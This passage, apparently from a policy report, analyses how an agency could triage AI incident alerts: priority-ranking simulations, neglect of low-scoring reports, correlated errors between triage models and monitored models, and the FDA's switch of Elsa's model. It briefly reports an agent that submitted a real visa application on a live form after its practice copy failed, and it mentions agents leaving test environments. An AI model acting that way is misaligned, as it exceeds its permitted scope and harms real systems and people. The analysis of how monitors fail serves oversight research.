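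To train a model on its own alerts, as Beidler and colleagues did with the international reports, an agency would have to read and label a lot of them. Their 340 or so extra training reports included roughly 117 serious ones, because a third of that collection was serious. If only 0.5% of an agency's alerts were serious, it would have to label about 23,400 to find 117 serious ones, which would take 3,900 hours at ten minutes each.

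Asking companies for the logs behind incidents they have already investigated would be faster. Anthropic, for instance, could supply the log of the May visa application as it stood before anyone noticed the problem, and the agency could mix it with ordinary alerts and see where the model ranked it. A few dozen such logs from several companies would test a triage model on the kind of text it would receive, although they would come only from incidents that somebody eventually noticed.

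## What a priority ranking leaves unread

Even if a triage model scored every alert correctly, an agency that could read only some of them would start at the top of the list each month and tend to leave the same kinds of alerts unread. This is the best use of its readers' time on any single day, but any harm from it would build up over months.

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates an authority in this position. Gómez and Fernández Llorca work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The simulation is more relevant than most of the evidence on triage because it concerns AI models, but it covers reports from people, not automated alerts.

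### An authority with half the capacity it needs

The simulated reports come from community platforms, where users post problems they have run into; crowdsourcing projects, where organisers recruit many people to look for problems; and expert assessments. The EU AI Act has rough equivalents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists four ways for outsiders to inform the authorities: alerts from a scientific panel, whistleblower reports, citizens' complaints, and complaints from companies that build on another company's model.

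Each report has a potential damage and an accessibility, which is roughly how easily people can run into the problem or exploit it. The priority score combines them:

score = log(1 + accessibility × damage)

Here are two invented reports, with accessibility on a scale from 0 to 1 and natural logarithms:

| Report | Accessibility | Damage | Product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user finds that a shop's chatbot invents refund rules | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 4.51 |
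| An expert finds a complicated way to make a model help with a cyberattack | 0.3 | 500 | 150 | 5.02 |

The authority would read the expert's report first. The logarithm brings large values closer together but doesn't change the order, because a larger product always has a larger logarithm. It affects the ranking only when the authority adds something else to the score.

Reports also differ in how much work they take, and the authority can do only half of the total. Cebrian and colleagues compare four policies for choosing the next report:

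| Policy | Which report the authority reads next | What happens to a kind of report that always scores low |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | The oldest | The authority reads it in turn, after a growing wait |
| Random | Any report | It has the same chance as any other |
| Priority | The one with the highest score | The authority doesn't reach it while higher scores keep arriving |
| Priority with diversity | One with a high score, adjusted to cover different types of risk | The authority reads some, depending on the adjustment |

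Over 100 runs, the reports the authority processed had a mean potential damage of about 559 under the priority policy and 181 in order of arrival. The priority policy's advantage is slightly smaller than these figures suggest, because high-scoring reports took more work. The average report required 11.18 units of effort under the priority policy and between 8.17 and 9.67 under the other three, so the authority processed 14% to 27% fewer reports. Per unit of effort, the priority policy covered 2.3 to 2.7 times as much potential damage as order of arrival, compared with 3.1 times per report.

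The result is also partly true by construction, because the priority policy selects reports largely for their damage and the comparison then measures the damage of the selected reports. A harder test would measure how much harm the authority prevented, which depends on whether anyone acts on the reports after reading them.

Cebrian and colleagues also used real data, 152,296 risky conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They compared only two policies on this data and ran each until every conversation had been read. The test can therefore show how much sooner an authority reaches the worst cases when it ranks them, but not what happens when some cases are never read.

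### How much depends on the assumptions

Expert reports do well under the priority policy partly because Cebrian and colleagues gave them higher damage values. The main text uses 500 for experts, and 100 and 200 for the other two sources, but a table in the same paper lists 250 for experts, and 100 and 150 for the others. With a damage value of 250, the expert's report in the example above would score 4.33 and drop below the one about refunds.

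The simulation assumes that experts report worse problems, so it can't be evidence that their reports should go first. The assumption is somewhat reasonable, since experts often look for dangerous capabilities while users report whatever they happen to notice. The size of the gap between 559 and 181 also depends on the assumed values, so an agency shouldn't expect the same threefold difference.

The simulated authority knows every report's damage and accessibility exactly, whereas real models often misjudge severity. Uninformative scores would make selection random, which should give a mean close to the 181 for order of arrival. An agency with imperfect scores would probably get a mean between that and the one for exact scores. It could do worse than random if the errors had a pattern, for example if the model gave low scores to badly written reports and the people with the most serious problems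 wrote them.

The WildChat test uses toxicity scores as a proxy for harm. These scores measure how offensive a text is, which has little to do with most events that would concern a regulator. The visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted would have scored close to zero.

The finding about neglect still holds despite all of this, because it requires only that some kinds of report consistently score lower than others. Suppose a fault produces one report a month. An authority that reads half of its reports at random has a 98% chance of having seen at least one after six months. If the fault always scores below the cut, an authority that follows a strict ranking will never read a report of it. The random share of readings described earlier would give such faults some chance of being seen, though a smaller one than reading half of all reports at random.

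### Small reports about large problems

Leaving low-scoring reports unread does no harm if the problems they describe are minor and stay minor. But the formula scores each report separately, and some large harms reach an agency only as many small reports. If 400 people each complain about the same fault, and accessibility × damage is 20 for every complaint, each complaint scores 3.04. A report with a product of 500 scores 6.22, and a steady supply of such reports would keep all 400 complaints unread, even though their products add up to 8,000.

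An agency can avoid this by grouping related complaints before scoring each group, provided that the model groups them correctly. However, scoring a group by its total number of complaints favours whoever sends the most copies.

Harms of this kind are already hard to see. Mengesha and colleagues describe five filters between a harm and a public incident database: someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and the database has to pick up the report. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer is likely to get through. As an example of harm that is unlikely to, they describe a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. None of those people can afford to pursue a case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone identifying the pattern.

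Automated monitoring doesn't fill this gap. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites an analysis in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. It adds that some diffuse harms are detected only through reports from the people affected. If an agency ranked these reports below alerts from companies' monitors, it would set aside its only source of information on those harms.

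### When reporters stop reporting

Cebrian and colleagues add two feedback effects to their model. First, sources keep sending reports if the authority pays attention to them, but send fewer if their reports go unread. Second, risks that nobody deals with return later as new incidents.

An authority that reads mostly expert reports could end up with a badly distorted picture of the risks. Experts may send more reports and communities fewer, until most of the intake concerns the risks that experts study. This would seem to confirm that the authority's priorities were right.

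Discouraged users send fewer reports, but an unrepaired fault gives more people something to report. If users are discouraged faster than the fault spreads, reports fall while the harm grows. If the fault spreads faster, the reports eventually become too numerous or too serious to ignore. Cebrian and colleagues give no values for these speeds, so their equations show how an authority could stop noticing a risk, but not how likely this is or how long it would take.

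Some evidence of the first effect comes from FixMyStreet, a British website that forwards complaints about potholes, broken streetlights and similar problems to local councils. *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation* (Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto) analysed 399,364 reports to the site. It estimated that 18.2% of users would report again within a year if their first problem was fixed within 35 days, compared with 11.6% if it was not. The comparison excluded users who had marked their own problems as fixed, because keen users are more likely both to do so and to report again.

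An effect of this size would hurt an agency slowly. If the agency resolved half of first-time reporters' problems, about 149 of every 1,000 would report again. If it resolved one in ten, about 123 would, or 18% fewer. The total number of reports would fall by much less, because most people report only once whatever happens. Sjoberg and colleagues found a smaller effect on the number of reports people sent over the year, and they don't claim to have proved that the repairs caused the difference. They also compared fixed problems with unfixed ones, so an agency that read every report but acted on few might discourage people just as much as one that left reports unread.

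People who report safety incidents at work give the same reason for losing interest. In *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, staff at South African public hospitals said they rarely heard what became of the incidents they reported. One nurse saw "no point in me reporting something" without a response, and a doctor said junior staff just filled in the form. These interviews explain why people might stop reporting, but not how many do.

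A direct feed of AI alerts would be less exposed to this, because monitoring software sends alerts whether or not anyone responds. But a company that never heard back about its voluntary near-miss reports might raise the alert threshold on its monitors or stop sending those reports. Legally required reports would continue, though perhaps with less detail. An agency would probably lose reports from the public first, because members of the public have no duty to report and no software to do it for them.

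### Making room for low-ranked reports

The diversity policy is meant to limit neglect while keeping the ranking. One way to do this is to add a bonus to the score of any report about a type of risk that the authority has rarely looked at. The effect depends on the size of the bonus. Because the score is a logarithm, adding 0.7 has about the same effect as doubling the product of accessibility and damage. One of the 400 complaints would need a bonus of about 3.2 to overtake the report that scores 6.22, which is like multiplying that product by 24. Cebrian and colleagues don't give a value for their diversity score, so readers can't tell from the paper how much coverage their version adds or what it displaces. They warn that even this policy may neglect systemic problems that the wider community reports.

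A quota would be easier to set and explain than a bonus. The hypothetical agency reads the 450 top-ranked alerts each month, and it could reserve 45 of those places for types of alert it hasn't read recently. About one in ten flagged alerts is serious, so the agency would miss about four serious alerts it would otherwise have read, or fewer if it skipped the least alarming ones. A quota and a bonus both need a list of types, so neither helps with a new kind of failure that the model assigns to a familiar type.

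NIST recently adopted a strict ranking for another overloaded stream, the submissions to its public database of software vulnerabilities. Its staff used to try to analyse every entry, adding details such as severity scores and the affected products. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear a backlog that had built up since early 2024. Since 15 April 2026 it has prioritised only entries that meet certain criteria. The others stay in the database, labelled "lowest priority", and NIST moved its old backlog into a "not scheduled" category.

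NIST admits that its criteria may miss some serious flaws, so anyone can email to ask for an analysis of a low-priority entry. An agency that ranked AI alerts could offer the same to anyone who had sent one. The agency would learn about some of its errors, and reporters would have a reason to stay in touch. But the offer would help only those who knew that the agency had ranked their report low. It would also suit companies with security staff much better than people in the postcodes Mengesha and colleagues describe, who may not know that a model was involved.

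### Priorities by epidemic phase

Another approach sets priorities for whole types of harm instead of individual reports. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow it from the way health agencies handled COVID-19, when case counts were too unreliable for precise estimates but governments still had to act. They place each type of AI incident in one of six phases:

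| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has reported an incident, which doesn't prove there were none |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and show no sustained growth |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use of the technology |
| Endemic and unmitigated | Incidents have settled at a high level, and countermeasures haven't helped much |
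| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild, and controls work |

Abraham and colleagues suggest using the phases for triage. A regulator could passively monitor types in the first two and send investigators to those that are expanding rapidly or are endemic and unmitigated. A stream of small complaints could then get attention because it was growing, even if no single complaint scored highly.

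The method needs three kinds of data besides the reports. The most important is exposure, or how much people use the technology. If alerts about agents leaving their test environments rise from 30 to 60 a month while test runs rise from one million to four million, the rate of alerts per run has halved. The regulator also needs to know how long reports take to arrive, because counts for recent months are too low until the late reports come in. For incidents that come from the news, it needs a measure of media attention to tell whether incidents have increased or only the coverage of them.

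Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check the results, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues assigned phases to each month using 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and again using the state's collision reports. The two sets of phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (kappa = 0.062). The database had no more than four incidents in any month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. Agreement remained low after adjusting for late reports.

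They conclude that experts should assign phases, using the statistics as one input, rather than leaving the decision to software alone. As a demonstration, they used incident reports and their own knowledge of the industry to identify when companies had started or stopped driving in California. Some of these dates matched shifts in the collision data. The test is weak because they already knew the industry's history. They also acknowledge that it identified changes in how much the cars drove, not in how dangerous the cars were.

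Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, are an example of a risk without good exposure data. Nobody counts how many people make them, so Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The adjusted figures showed a lasting rise from March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and this result held when they varied the settings. The phase was less clear. Under their own rules, the period was "endemic and mitigated", but they changed this to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the risk overall. Under the triage proposal, the choice between "mitigated" and "unmitigated" decides whether investigators get involved.

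An agency that received AI alerts directly might get better exposure data than this, because there are few frontier developers and they could report how many agent runs they have each month. It would still need an exception for new and severe failures, because the first case of an agent breaking into a government system would count as a rare occurrence, which calls only for passive monitoring. Abraham and colleagues do allow fixed safety rules to override the phases, for example for critical infrastructure.

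The phases also depend on people continuing to report. If users stopped complaining about a harm because the agency never answered, reports would fall just as they would if companies had brought the harm under control, and the agency would move its investigators elsewhere.

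## Whether the triage model fails where the monitored system fails

Only a few companies develop the most capable language models, so an agency could easily end up using a model to triage alerts about that same model or a close relative. If the triage model shares blind spots with the monitored model, it will tend to underrate the alerts that the developer's own checks also underrated. This is called correlated failure, meaning that two systems err on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. It makes the triage model less useful as a second opinion, which the agency needs most when the first opinion is wrong.

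### What the two sides can share

| What they share | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The same model | The triage model rates an agent's mistake as harmless because it would have made the same mistake |
| A model family or training data | Two different models have learned the same wrong assumption |
| A hosting company | One outage stops the developer's monitor and the triage model together |
| The developer's wording or severity grade | The triage model repeats a misjudgement that arrived with the alert |

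Anthropic's agent used the live visa form because its practice copy didn't load. A triage model that treats this as sensible problem-solving would rank the alert low. This risk is probably highest if the agent and the triage model are the same model, but another company's model could have learned the same tendency from similar training data. OpenAI's AI-assisted review of its records also carried this risk if the company used its own models.

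Switching to another triage model doesn't correct a misleading alert. If the developer's model had summarised the log as "agent completed the form on an alternative page", every model and person who relied on the summary would have started from the same error. A calm summary with a low grade attached could also sway a triage model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) summarises earlier research in which sentiment and the bandwagon effect (following what others supposedly think) swayed models that judged other models' answers.

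An outage delays alerts without changing how they are rated. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that critical functions that depend on the same few cloud and model providers have a single point of failure. Staff would notice an outage, and ordinary software on the agency's own computers could keep applying fixed rules until the service returned. Misjudgements shared by the triage model and the monitored system are harder to notice because both seem to be working normally.

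### How correlation changes the number of missed alerts

Suppose the developer's monitor grades each alert, the agency's model rates it without seeing that grade, and each underrates 10% of serious alerts. If their errors are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of serious alerts are underrated by both.

The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. To calculate it, count each error as 1 and each correct rating as 0. If both systems have the same error rate p, then:

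ρ = (share of alerts that both underrate − p²) ÷ p(1 − p)

Rearranging this gives the share that both underrate:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

The hypothetical agency receives 50 serious alerts a month, and the developer's monitor and the agency's model each underrate five of them. Both underrate the same alert about six times a year if their errors are independent, and 33 times a year (2.75 times a month) if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, the agency's model catches only 2.25 of the five alerts that the monitor underrates each month, instead of 4.5.

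The agency's model has a recall of 90% in both cases, so the agency wouldn't see this from recall alone. Measured recall could even be too high. If the developer's monitor held back the five alerts it underrated, the agency would receive the other 45. With a correlation of 0.5, the agency's model would underrate only 2.25 of those on average. The agency would then measure a recall of 95%, partly because it never received the alerts its model was most likely to underrate.

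### An experiment with separately written programs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several people write the same program separately, and a computer uses the output that most of the programs produce. The method depends on the programs failing on different inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with it again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce.

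In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After passing 200 test cases, each program ran a million more, and the researchers compared its output with that of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as often as their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

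The students were told not to discuss the project, and the shared faults involved programs from both universities. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults affected more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get the same parts wrong.

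Knight and Leveson tested only one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* complains of inaccurate statements about the work. Knight and Leveson concluded that separate programs may be less reliable together than the theory predicts, but can still be worth having. Developers train language models on overlapping data, so there is even less reason to assume that those models fail independently.

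### How often language models make the same errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another set of 14,042. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set (13% if they had picked at random) and 60% of the time in the second (33% at random). Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

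The 60% can't replace ρ in the formula because it measures how often two models' wrong answers match, not how often both models are wrong. If a triage model can only answer "serious" or "not serious", two wrong answers about the same alert always match.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task more like triage. They defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and a person's. For typical models from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation probably comes from the human ratings, because an odd score from the person makes all 20 models seem to err in the same direction.

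*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Its measure of similarity adjusts for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, but also uses the probability each model gives to each answer. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this. The study covers only multiple-choice questions. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated financial markets, where two capable models from different companies had more correlated errors than two weak models from one company.

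Two studies from 2026 measured ρ directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer to each of the 1,000 questions was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, though independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

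independent votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × ρ)

For nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this gives about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, by having them pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. On 300 pairs from a safety-training dataset, their average accuracy was only 71% and the correlation was 0.60. At the hypothetical agency, a correlation of 0.56 would mean that both sides underrated about three serious alerts a month.

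### Leniency towards a model's own output

If the triage model is the same as the monitored system, it may also be too lenient. This leniency is hard to measure, since a good model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for confusing bias with quality.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, dealt with this by using criteria that software can check, such as whether a response avoids commas, and then looking only at responses that had failed a criterion. Eleven of the 12 models wrongly passed their own failures more often than those of unrelated models, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. The bias was stronger on programming tasks. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated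 models, although 97% of its judgements overall were correct. Models also tended to favour others from their own family.

On medical questions, the bias was greater for criteria that described something a response should not do. This is a bad sign for triage, since an agency mostly wants to know whether an agent did something it shouldn't have. A vote among models from five families reduced the bias on the software-checked criteria but didn't remove it.

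Removing the monitored system's name from alerts would probably help little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and hiding which model had written each answer reduced their bias by only about 8%. The agency's model reads each alert as new material, which may help more. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated an action as safer when it appeared as their own previous step than when they read it in a fresh conversation.

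### Using a different model family

Using a triage model from a different family is the obvious remedy, but studies disagree about how much it helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops, found a clear benefit. Kohli found a small one, and Hossain and colleagues found none among frontier models. The last two columns apply each correlation to the hypothetical agency's monthly alerts, assuming, as before, that each side underrates 10% of the serious ones.

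| Study | Correlation, same family or company | Correlation, different ones | Alerts both underrate, same | Alerts both underrate, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.42 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

Switching to a model from a different family would let the agency catch at most about one more serious alert a month, and that gain would disappear if the new model were less accurate. With the *SynthAVE* correlations, if the new model underrated 20% of serious alerts, about three a month would be underrated by both sides, slightly more than before.

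Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download. But the small models were wrong on 34% of the pairs, compared with 11% for the frontier models. At those rates, a frontier model and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8% of pairs, compared with about 5.3% for two frontier models from different companies. The small model errs on different cases, but so often that it is hardly a better check, and it would produce far more false alarms.

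Variety is therefore not worth much in itself. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question several common objections to using one algorithm for every decision in a field such as hiring or lending. They also doubt that the practice can be condemned simply by analogy with farming, where planting a single crop raises the risk of total crop failure. In Kohli's tests, the best single model did about as well as a vote of all nine models, or better.

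### Classifiers, fixed rules and people

A small classifier trained only on alerts might avoid some of the assumptions that large models learn from general text, but it can still be very inaccurate. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) compared a word list, a small classifier and three language models built for safety screening at detecting hate speech in 11 languages. Depending on the language, the classifier missed 19% to 54% of the hateful cases and wrongly flagged 39% to 62% of the harmless ones. No system kept both kinds of error low in any language, though the three language models were used outside their intended task.

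Models built for safety can also perform poorly. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested safety models on Southeast Asian languages and cultures. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety model, misclassified over 99% of the cases in which a harmless prompt had led to a harmful response. It is also a fine-tuned version of a general Llama model, so an agency that used it to triage alerts about Llama agents would still be using a closely related model.

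Fixed rules don't learn from training data, and staff can read them to see what they will miss. But rules can still inherit the developer's errors through the fields they check. If the developer's model wrongly enters "no" in the field for contact with government systems, a rule that checks that field won't fire, and the triage model may accept the answer too. The agency can reduce this risk by basing rules on facts that software records directly, such as the address in the log.

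People probably make more varied errors than models do. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models, but the study treats the people as interchangeable and doesn't test whether they err on the same questions as models. People's independence also depends on what they read, because someone who reads only the developer's summary can't correct an error in it. Readers should therefore start with the log. They will still miss some serious alerts, but those misses should depend less on which model the developer uses.

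### Whether the correlations apply to alerts

All of these correlations come from tasks other than triaging AI alerts, such as comparing sentences or labelling products. Hossain and colleagues warn against assuming that their estimates apply to very different tasks. Models that make the same errors on benchmark questions may therefore not make the same errors on alerts.

Some of the shared errors may come from wrong answers in the benchmark. If the benchmark's answer is wrong and all the models are right, the study counts an error for every model. This matters most for accurate models, because they have few other errors. Suppose three models each have an apparent error rate of 8%, and 3 percentage points of that come from wrong answers in the benchmark. Even if their real errors were independent, the measured correlation would be about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong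 answers by randomly changing up to 10% of the benchmark's answers, and the correlation hardly moved, but the models they tested were small and wrong on more than a third of the pairs.

Ambiguous questions could have a similar effect in Kohli's study, which deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. But even on questions where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3.

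Evidence is mixed on whether models give harmful responses to the same prompts. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) gave almost 6,000 prompts to seven models from three families. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18, which suggests that most failures are not universal. However, the three models from the Gemma family all failed on at least 61 of the same prompts. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, they would have shared about one. Part of this gap arises because some prompts are more likely to draw a harmful response from any model.

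Models could also share more errors on alerts than on benchmarks. If the forty lines of log omit the fact that made an event serious, every model that reads them is likely to underrate the event.

An agency could answer this question for its own models with a variant of the earlier test that mixes logs from companies' past incidents with ordinary alerts. The logs should come from serious incidents that the developers' monitors at first underrated, and should omit the developers' summaries and grades. If the model's errors were independent of the monitors' errors, the model would underrate about 2 of 20 such logs at the rates used here. If the correlation were 0.5, it would underrate about 11. Twenty logs would usually be enough to tell these cases apart. A random sample of serious alerts would have to be much larger, because the monitors and the model would both underrate only about one alert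 in 100 if their errors were independent, and five or six if the correlation were 0.5.

The agency could test whether using a different model family reduces shared errors by running several triage models on the same logs, including one from the developer's own family. It wouldn't need to know why the errors coincided because, as Knight and Leveson argued about their programs, it matters in operation only that they fail on the same input. But the test can include only incidents that someone eventually noticed, so it would probably make shared errors look rarer than they are.

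A test this small is possible only because the assumed error rates are high. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment could show that separately written programs fail independently when they fail as rarely as life-critical software must. An agency would have the same difficulty if the monitor and the triage model each underrated only one serious alert in 10,000, because it could wait many years for an alert that both underrated.

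## Dependence on a supplier the agency may also regulate

Choosing a triage model from a different family than the monitored system only shifts the agency's dependence to another company. Unless the agency runs the model itself, it rents access from a developer, which can change or withdraw the model. A government can also forbid the model's use. With rented access, every alert passes through the developer's service, so the company may see confidential alerts about itself or its rivals. The agency's staff may also lack the skill to replace the model or to check that a replacement works.

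In 2026 the FDA had to replace the main model behind Elsa, its assistant for summarising adverse events and other tasks. Elsa doesn't triage alerts about AI systems, but the case shows how quickly an agency can lose its main model.

### How Elsa moved from Claude to Gemini

The consultancy Deloitte built Elsa around Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Elsa searches FDA documents for relevant passages and passes them to the model along with written instructions. Deloitte tuned both the search and the instructions to Claude, according to *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026), which two lawyers wrote for companies that run clinical trials.

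On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because of a dispute over a defence contract, not a technical fault in Elsa. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) explains that Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use.

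The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, cut off access to Claude on Monday 2 March, three days after the order. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* quotes the email telling staff to move their work to another approved tool. An FDA employee could still use Claude through Elsa that day, but a banner on an internal website said that Google's Gemini was already available in Elsa and would become its primary model. The FDA had made that change by late May, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026). The FDA doesn't seem to have said which version of Gemini it uses or when it removed Claude.

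The FDA may have changed its cloud host as well. Axios (2026) reported that the agency had built Elsa in Amazon's government cloud, and the FDA announced in May that the new version, Elsa 4.0, runs in Google's cloud. Athni contradicts Axios, placing even the first version in Google's cloud. If Axios is right, the agency replaced both the model and its cloud host in less than ten weeks.

The employee who spoke to NOTUS said the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". Staff had spent a year learning to write prompts, and the employee said nothing could replace Claude Sonnet 4.5 for serious scientific work. This is one anonymous opinion from the day of the cut-off, so it is better evidence of how much work the switch made obsolete than of how well Gemini performed afterwards. Elsa had been unreliable with Claude too. In 2025 a reviewer said it had invented FDA guidance documents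 convincing enough that colleagues looked for them.

It is unclear whether the FDA revalidated Elsa by testing whether its outputs were still good enough after its model changed. The agency has a suitable tool in REN Bench, which Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* describes as an automated framework that checks language models' outputs against the FDA's own datasets. But neither Skadden's report nor the FDA's announcement mentions a comparison of Gemini with Claude. In *Elsa's AI Model Migration*, Chew and Yang (2026) found little public information about Deloitte's testing plans. When Fierce Biotech published *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*, HHS had not answered its question about the effect on the FDA's work.

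The FDA says instead that its experts verify everything that goes into and comes out of Elsa. This is a reasonable safeguard for a summary that a reviewer is about to use, if the reviewer has time to check it. It would do little for a triage model, because nobody reads most of the alerts that the model ranks low.

### Where the order and the lawsuits stand

Anthropic sued in two courts and has won in one of them.

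| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect on a civilian agency such as the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | It has to stop |
| 26 March | A federal judge in California temporarily blocks the order | It may use Claude again, after a week's delay |
| 27 August | The same judge blocks the order permanently | It may use Claude but doesn't have to |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a separate Pentagon designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk | None directly |
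| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing by the full appeals court | None |

In August, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her finding that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she ruled in favour of agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. HHS doesn't appear to have said whether it has restored Claude.

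The first injunction came 27 days after the order. By then, HHS had already cut off Claude and the FDA was preparing to make Gemini the main model for Elsa. Even if a court lifts a ban within weeks, an agency that has already rewritten its instructions and retrained its staff for another model has little reason to switch back.

The Washington court, applying a different law, instead upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that, because Anthropic had trained Claude not to do certain things, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* also reports Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent, which argued that Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that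 openly builds in safety restrictions. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

The designation covers the Pentagon's systems, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the NSA may be unable to use Claude to sort the near-miss reports that companies send it. The court's worry about trained restrictions also applies, in a milder form, to triage. An alert about a cyberattack might contain the attack code, and a model trained not to help with attacks could refuse to process it. The agency should treat a refusal the same way as an answer of "cannot tell" and give the alert to a person.

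Agencies outside the United States also risk losing access to a model through US export controls. In June, the Trump administration used these controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it feared that users could bypass their security restrictions. It lifted the controls a few weeks later, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. A foreign regulator that relied on either model could have lost it through a decision in which neither the regulator nor Anthropic had any say.

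### What a supplier could learn from the alerts

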